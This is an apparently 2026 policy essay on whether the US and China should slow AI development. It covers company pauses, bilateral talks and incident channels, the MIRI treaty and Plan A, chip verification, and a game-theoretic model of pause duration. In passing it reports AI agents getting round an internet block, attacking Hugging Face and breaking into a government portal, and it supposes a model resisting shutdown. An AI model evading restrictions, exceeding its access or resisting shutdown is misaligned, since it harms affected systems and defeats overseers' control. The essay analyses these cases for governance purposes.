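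ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about slowing down alone. Amodei's limit assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, but Chinese companies get much of their speed from following American ones. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. Chinese companies distil American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data for far less a few months after American companies paid full price. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of this help.

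If American companies stopped improving their models tomorrow, Chinese companies could keep learning from them and might catch up in roughly six or seven months, which is how far behind they are now. Pulling ahead would probably be much harder, because they would have nobody to follow and far less compute than the American companies.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit what companies use to make progress, such as compute or the AI that helps with their research. America would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. By the Institute for Progress's figures, American companies could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk also suspects that the true lead is about two months longer than public tests show, because American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models.

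The second way is to wait longer before releasing finished models. Chinese companies would then have to wait for new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. But this wouldn't slow the development of dangerous models inside the companies delaying release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so while still in testing.

These estimates are rough, and the hope for a longer American lead partly conflicts with the hope that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow. But Chinese companies would then depend less on new American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

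### Is any lead large enough?

Qian objects that the moment to slow down may never arrive. People in Washington couldn't tell her how large a lead would be enough, but they still wanted stricter export controls so that America would be further ahead and more comfortable slowing down. Judging by American policy, she thinks the real answer is "the larger, the better".

If so, the plan defeats itself, because one obvious way to widen the lead is to push American AI forward faster, including by using AI to build better AI, which is what Amodei most wants to limit. Qian also thinks Americans would find other reasons to worry if the lead grew. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

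Nobody can prove that American politicians would keep raising the lead they require before slowing down, but they have given little sign of how large a lead would be enough. They could answer Qian by choosing a figure now. For example, Congress could require American companies to spend three months of the lead on safety once independent tests put it at nine months. A politician who rejected every such figure would be using the lead as an excuse not to slow down.

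In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what America is supposed to lead in, how long its lead has to last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. He also asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

### The case that racing defeats itself

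Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in any country's interest, even if that country cares only about itself. Their reasons correspond closely to three variables in the game, and each makes racing less attractive. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, which raises p. Winning is worth less than racers think, which lowers W, because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else and spies could soon erase its advantage. Cooperation could deliver most of the benefits of AI at much less risk, which raises C.

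They and Rendall have since described three dangers of a race for superintelligence. The simplest is that the United States might lose. A government that starts a race because it is ahead could end up second in a more hostile world.

Another danger is war. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, so both sides might think they were stronger and expect to win. States have attacked rivals before to stop them from gaining a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over a technology that still sounds like science fiction, but they think this could change if one government saw that the other's AI was improving itself explosively. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because Beijing claims the island and it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

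The last danger is that people lose control of the AI altogether. A race leaves less time for safety research, takes money and staff away from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Secrecy keeps the public from discussing the risks. If several laboratories can build superintelligence, the least cautious one may determine what happens to everybody, even if the others are careful.

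These dangers also apply to Aschenbrenner's plan to win a healthy lead and use it for safety work. America would have to reach superintelligence without first provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting American safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. It would also need a government that wanted to use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

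Someone who favours racing can accept most of this and still argue that Washington can't choose mutual restraint by itself. If China races anyway, American restraint leaves the danger of losing control in place and makes it more likely that a Chinese laboratory builds the dangerous system. Chinese laboratories have mostly had worse safety grades than American ones. On this view, only a lead lets anyone be careful, and Armstrong's model supports that. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

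This reply is strong if China is already racing for superintelligence. China probably isn't, and an American sprint could prompt it to start. The reply is also a better argument for having a lead than for extending it at full speed. If the lead is meant to provide time for safety work, the leader has to stop extending it at some point and use that time.

### What American companies have tried

Companies made some attempts to slow down in 2026, and employees of the leading laboratories wrote an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei links to in his essay. Staff have some power over AI companies because skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. But this pressure works mainly inside America,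 because a DeepSeek researcher who needs permission to travel can't easily threaten to leave for a more careful company in San Francisco.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind, restarting it on 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

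OpenAI had announced a broader pause by 25 September, after the agent in training got round its internet block. The pause covered other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company is confident, so this pause is harder to check than one with an end date.

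These pauses show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks without collapsing. But the companies stopped because their security had failed and started again when they thought they had fixed it, so this wasn't pacing in Amodei's sense. They also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after describing its pause, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

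Public test scores can't show whether Chinese companies gained from the pauses, because two weeks is much less than the margin of error in any estimate of the lag. Each pause also covered only part of one company's work, so the best American models could keep improving elsewhere. Chinese companies could have gained a little time, or lost some because they had fewer new models to learn from. Only a longer pause across the whole American industry would properly test Amodei's fear that China would pull ahead.

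### What Trump would have to change

American companies can't arrange a pause like that by themselves, because they need the government to exempt them from competition law and to bind any company that refuses. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal within two days. The New Indian Express reports that within three days Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In late September, according to CBS News and the Associated Press, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

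In the terms of the game, Trump gives W a very high value and p a very low one, so racing is the obvious choice for him. Telling him that a race is bad for both countries won't change his mind if he expects to win it safely. Evidence that American companies can't control their models might change his mind, because it would raise his estimate of p.

### Could China go first?

China would give up less than America by slowing down, because it isn't in the lead. Suppose China has a one in five chance of beating America if both race. With the original numbers, and the risk of disaster still doubling when both race, China does better by holding back if the risk from America racing alone is above about 8%. China would probably lose the race anyway, and racing would make a disaster more likely for China too.

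Chinese leaders may instead think an American victory would be a disaster for them, worth −10 rather than 0, in which case the figure rises from 8% to about 22%. Trump gave them a reason to think so in July, when he said that America's goal must be "to dominate the future", according to *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an article by the head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A Chinese slowdown would also do little about the most advanced systems, which are American. It might mainly weaken the argument that America can't slow down because of China, though Qian's account suggests that many Americans would wait for the next sign of a Chinese advantage.

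Either country can still do some useful things without waiting for the other. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American laboratory that found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their makers could publish it, and Chinese companies would probably copy it. But some safety methods might also make models more useful, and publishing those would reduce America's lead.

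Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible. He doesn't expect the pause to be long enough by itself. It would be meant to gain time and show China that America is serious, so that the two governments could negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he would have America resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead, and also try to slow China down.

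A short American pause would make better use of the lead than waiting for it to grow. In a stag hunt, each side needs a reason to trust the other, and a country that slows its own progress is more convincing than one that only makes a speech. Because the lead is several months long, Washington could pause for a month or two and still be ahead if Beijing didn't respond. But unlike the company pauses of 2026, this one would have to cover every leading American company and be visible to Beijing. The president would also have to be willing to try it.

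## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. According to Washington, they have also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. Nothing they have announced slows AI development. None of it is a treaty, so either government could drop its promises without breaking international law.

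| Meeting | What it produced on AI | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks | Both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Busan, October 2025 | No known agreement | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise to hold talks between the governments | Both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A named dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
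| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military action | Only the United States |

### Two years without talks

The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington mainly wanted to manage the risks of AI. Beijing also saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement.

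That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks, according to the Chinese account translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The second round never took place. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI.

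In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi did make one clear promise, affirming that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This probably required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. The promise also still allows AI to influence a president's decision, for example by analysing the radar data used to judge whether an attack has begun.

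Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term, but they didn't take up AI until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Bessent described a narrower aim. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* quotes him as promising a "protocol" to keep the best models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. This concern was topical because Anthropic had announced Mythos a month earlier. The two governments could keep models away from such groups without slowing AI development.

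### The incident channel

On 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed a system for reporting AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Chinese state radio counts this meeting as the first round of the new AI dialogue and says it took place within the two countries' trade talks.

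Both presidents then approved the plan. etnet's *【習特會】中美達成八點成果共識，包括300億美元對等降稅安排、建立人工智能對話* (2026) gives Beijing's list of eight results from the summit. Under the seventh, the two sides would set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and create a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which could help if one country mistook a runaway AI for an attack.

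The White House announced much the same thing, but Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry didn't confirm that the leaders had agreed to this. It said it respected the American wording and that countries could seek consensus as the technology developed, but in its own list it still called the talks an AI dialogue.

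Under the White House's usage, a US-China ban on superintelligence would cover even a chatbot that helps people return shoes, so any serious agreement would have to define the word.

The term "incident" also needs a definition. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it covers a stolen model, a break-in by an AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Neither government has published an answer.

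Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he promised a direct channel for either country to quickly warn the other. He also expected the two sides to share good methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be useful, but his speech does not commit China to any of it.

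### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He also said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

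Beijing's account is much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could apply equally to weapons and chatbots. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the meeting included the military agreement.

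Bessent's two sentences also set different limits, since one would have humans take part in "any" military decision and the other only in "major" actions. Some warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might not react in time. An AI running such a gun would break the first rule but probably not the second. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the further question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

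Even a strict rule might achieve less than it seems to, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target may simply accept what the AI recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever it recommends, unless there are clear rules on which decisions humans must make.

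The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more than the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, but it is weaker because only one side has described it. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report first published by The Epoch Times. He doesn't appear to have said what they were.

### Did the November talks take place?

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether the dialogue's planned meeting took place. On 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Wallstreetcn reported that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later gave the date as 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened. They may have held it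 quietly, but the missing second round of 2024 is a reason not to assume so.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it partly as a setting for that meeting. Neither government has announced an AI agreement to sign there. Trade may take up most of the time, since the two countries still have to settle their planned tariff cuts. Their trade truce also expires on 10 January, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

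### Why neither government has agreed to slow down

Nothing reported so far limits how much compute a company may use, how capable its models may become or how much of its research it may hand over to AI. Neither country has promised the other that it will test a model before release or report a large training run, and neither may inspect the other's laboratories. (America's November chip rule may slow China down, but China didn't agree to it.)

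Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would come closer to regulating the companies themselves, but would not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff.

Trump says he refuses limits because they would waste the technology's potential. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, which he called "almost completely good". But soon afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

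These statements conflict less than they appear to, because Trump seems willing to accept mild rules that he has personally agreed with Xi, as long as they don't cost much. He told Fox that he would not accept regulation that was "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year expecting rapid progress, so a real slowdown would almost certainly cost more than he would accept.

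Other American politicians disagree with him. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her party gained seats in the midterm elections that month, but it would need far more support to pass such a law over Trump's veto.

China's foreign ministry talks about who should govern AI but says little about how fast it should advance. On 28 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should have the central role and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. In November a journalist asked about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. Mao Ning replied for the ministry that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according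 to Jiemian, a Chinese news site.

State media have been blunter. Global Times dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as a way to hold China back. That argument has an obvious appeal for Beijing, because if both countries stopped today, the United States would stay ahead. A slowdown that also kept the American chip controls would look even worse. But China could reject Amodei's terms and might still accept a slowdown it considered fair.

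Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, came close to endorsing the idea in September, when he said on Chinese state radio that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace and direction of AI. He doesn't speak for the government, and "pace" is vague. But state radio was evidently willing to broadcast the suggestion that governments might control how fast AI advances.

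The two governments also disagree about where to make rules. Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role, and Trump rejects anything he considers globalist. For now, then, direct talks are the only forum both accept.

### Three modest proposals

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the American lead helps in one way, because it makes Trump confident enough to allow talks. But Chan also calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

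Shenzhen hasn't yet proved McGuire wrong. Even if Beijing confirms the military agreement, Bessent himself says it has nothing to do with the competition over AI. Any progress soon therefore has to come from something both countries can do while they compete. There are three proposals for what that could be.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes that each country make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two would meanwhile share warnings and methods, such as ways to test whether a model can design new pathogens or escape its operator's control.

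Some of these methods could also help a rival build more capable AI, so Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. He also thinks America could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models.

Sheehan's proposal doesn't require trust. Officials can claim to take a danger seriously when they don't, but a detailed discussion of how to test for it is hard to fake. In a stag hunt, such discussions could give each government a reason to trust the other's caution. They wouldn't help if one government thought the risk was small and expected to win. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough.

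He also warns against letting China offer to make its AI safer in return for weaker chip controls, because a government that makes AI safe only as a concession is unlikely to do it well. This is one reason to worry about holding the AI talks within the trade talks, whose purpose is bargaining. But the trade talks have given AI the attention of a treasury secretary and a vice-premier, which it might not have received in a meeting of specialists.

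The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong proposes that the two governments use a common scale to rate changes in AI risk and decide how to respond. If a model broke out of a test but harmed nobody, American officials might call it a software fault while Chinese officials called it a loss of control. With a shared scale, both might rate it level two out of five, which would call for an exchange of technical details. Level four would call for a conversation between the presidents.

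Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes unofficial talks in which experts from the two countries worked on a framework for ranking AI risks, tried it on particular cases and compared what each side means by "loss of control". A shared scale would make a panicked misunderstanding less likely. But a government could still rate its own incidents too low to avoid embarrassment, and would be most tempted to do so when they were serious.

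**A threshold for warnings.** The third proposal would define which incidents call for a warning through the September channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Chan expects warnings only for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

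The choice matters because the attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. Neither test clearly covers an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health portal, because Australia is a third country. A model that resisted being switched off inside its own laboratory would probably meet neither test, though it could be the most important warning of all. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would include unexpected behaviour during research, which seems wise. But if the threshold is very low, officials may miss a serious warning among many trivial ones.

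A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent for warning a rival about accidents. It bound each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war, but did not require either to give up any missiles. A similar agreement on AI could be just as useful if an American AI agent got into a Chinese power grid and Beijing had to decide within hours whether China was under attack.

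But a channel works only if both governments are willing to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused. Triolo thinks an AI channel could survive periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

He also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Even OpenAI was slow to realise its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Washington wouldn't have known whose they were and so couldn't have told Beijing.

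## What would a verified joint slowdown require?

A verified joint slowdown would require the United States and China to find nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, let each other's inspectors check what those chips were doing, and be able to respond to a breakout before it succeeded. Researchers have worked out two designs in detail. Neither government has adopted either one, and some of the equipment inspectors would need doesn't exist yet.

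### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The stricter design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the US and China. The two countries would start as the only members of its executive council and press all other countries to join the coalition. They think a halt by the US and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

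The draft limits how much computation anyone can use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, four times the maximum, and China's proposed export rules start at 10²⁶. Companies could keep running the models they already have, but they couldn't train another one on the scale of R1.

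Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take two to four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, so using them to break that limit would be impractical. They could pass the lower limit of 10²² in a week or two, however, so inspectors would find that limit much harder to enforce.

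The draft also bans some research, because better methods would make the limits useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. At MIRI's own estimate of at least a 16-fold fall each year, the same drop would take no more than about 20 months.

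The research ban would cover work that makes general models more capable, but not narrow uses of AI such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so officials could interview them. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method would probably mean that somebody had been doing banned research.

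The halt could last for decades. It would end when researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up America's lead, expose some secrets and give governments powers they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous and would concentrate power even more.

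The draft may already be going out of date. It mainly restricts training, so it works best if the halt begins before anyone has a model that can do much of AI research by itself. Once such a model exists, inspectors would also have to control how people used finished models, which would be far more intrusive. According to Amodei, AI companies have already begun using AI to build the next generation of AI.

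### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, proposes a less restrictive design called Plan A. Like their earlier *AI 2027*, it is a story about the future, but this one is a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted.

In Plan A, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them all into licensed data centres, where each government can audit the other's. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training better models there, up to a capability limit that both governments raise at the same time.

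Under the plan, the pause begins in 2035, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries watch for anything suspicious. Development restarts in 2040, but Kokotajlo says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved.

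MIRI would restrict research, but Plan A would make companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Kokotajlo expects publication to speed up safety work, expose dangerous practices and let other companies and countries catch up. Beijing has an obvious reason to like that because, as Alexander points out, China is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement. For the same reason, an American president would find Plan A hard to accept.

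Plan A includes measures in case the agreement collapses. By then the world would have built ten or a hundred times as much compute, so the new race would be much faster than the old one. To prevent this, each country would hold a kill switch for the data centres its rival had built since the deal. Alternatively, the US could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's chips without bombing the other's territory.

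Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives to Plan A are worse.

### How inspectors would check

Both designs rely on chips because chips are much easier to find than ideas or data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that training a frontier model takes huge amounts of compute, usually kept in large data centres. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to their destinations. They would trace older chips through sales records, satellite pictures and electricity bills. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could trace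 98.5% of existing chips.

The chips then have to stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and put up security cameras. Governments could start doing this immediately. A more advanced method is to send a chip a coded signal from a computer at a known place and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away.

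Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors need to distinguish chips that serve customers from chips that train a new model. One clue is that the chips in a large training run exchange data almost constantly. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, from MIRI, describes a more direct check. The data centre declares what work it is doing, devices on its network cables record the traffic between chips, and inspectors rerun some of the work to see whether they get the same results.

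Inspectors wouldn't need to repeat much of a company's reported computing work to check it. If the company lies about 1% of the work and inspectors repeat 300 pieces chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This method works well for chips that inspectors know about, but it can't detect work done in a data centre they haven't found.

That is one reason both designs also rely on people to report what they know. A researcher might know about a secret data centre, or about a discovery that hasn't yet needed many chips. She must be able to tell inspectors privately and leave the country with her family if her government finds out. Beijing's travel restrictions on AI staff and their families would make this very risky for a Chinese whistleblower. An American who revealed a classified project could go to prison. A serious treaty would need to protect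 whistleblowers from their own governments, perhaps by guaranteeing researchers and their families the right to travel.

Time is a bigger obstacle to verification than money. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and then add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could learn to verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they haven't done so yet. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a tiny field that lacks people and money and is still discussing when and how to involve Chinese researchers.

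### How a government could cheat

The simplest way to cheat is to hide some chips, and the missing 1.5% is a lot of computing power. 1.5% of China's June 2026 computing capacity would be about 33 exaflops, roughly what 33,000 H100s can do, if the Chinese figure uses the usual measure. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 slightly weaker chips.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is reassuring, but *Additional research for Plan A* says the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still substantially uncertain.

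Suspicion alone could end an AI agreement, because even an honest government couldn't prove that it had no secret data centre. Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons in 2003, but it couldn't convince the American government of that, and the US invaded.

Better algorithms make every hidden chip more dangerous. Plan A would publish new methods, so a secret project could copy them. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader suggested that governments instead keep the most advanced methods secret, and that Chinese officials sit in American laboratories and vice versa. Another participant replied that if somebody then found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret. The objection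 seems right, but it also applies to Plan A, since publication would give both governments the same knowledge. MIRI's ban is meant to prevent the discovery itself, which would be safer if it worked. It is also the rule that inspectors would find hardest to enforce, because new ideas can't be counted the way chips can.

Inspections could also become a cover for spying. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn how to attack it, and a device that copies network traffic would be valuable to hackers who broke into it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to Alexander's claim that the system would be "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the first declaration of chips and whoever settled disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether a country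 has broken its promise, but can't give it a reason to keep it when its leader or the balance of power changes.

The two governments would need to be able to catch a breakout often enough, and early enough, that neither thought it worth trying. That wouldn't require perfect inspections, though Friedman is right that no inspection system removes the need for trust.

### How long could a pause last?

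The economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University has tried to calculate what a verified joint slowdown would require. His November working paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), finds that a pause becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts, even if both countries obey it. He wrote the paper alone, used Claude to derive and check the algebra, and checked the results himself.

Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. If the leader halts, diffusion is fast at first but fades as the follower runs out of things to copy. The last part of the gap is the slowest to close, because the follower has to rely on its own research.

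In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a, and diffusion closes a fixed share of what remains, δ. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

The more a follower depends on diffusion, the longer it takes to close a given lag. In Gan's main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to close a six-month lag. Gan took the lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81% from them, so these numbers aren't measurements of China.

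If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but they keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a country needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so the fastest it could do research doubles every year. A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited two years before cheating, it would need only 5.74 months, which would give the leader less than half as long to notice and respond.

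Gan gives each outcome a value to see whether either country would cheat. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1 to each, and cheating without being caught in time is worth 3.2 to the cheater. If one country catches the other in time, it restarts its own programme and they race. Cheating therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of mutual restraint.

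As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32% chance, and faster inspections reduce each country's payoff more. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from restraint (2.5) and racing (1).

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
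| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the two countries would rather race than pay it. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep cooperating until month 31.8. By then, too little of the example's 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never start cooperating.

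The agreement also ends sooner if the leader is slow to restart its programme after catching the follower cheating. Cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. If both countries do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, restraint becomes more valuable and cooperation can last until month 25.5.

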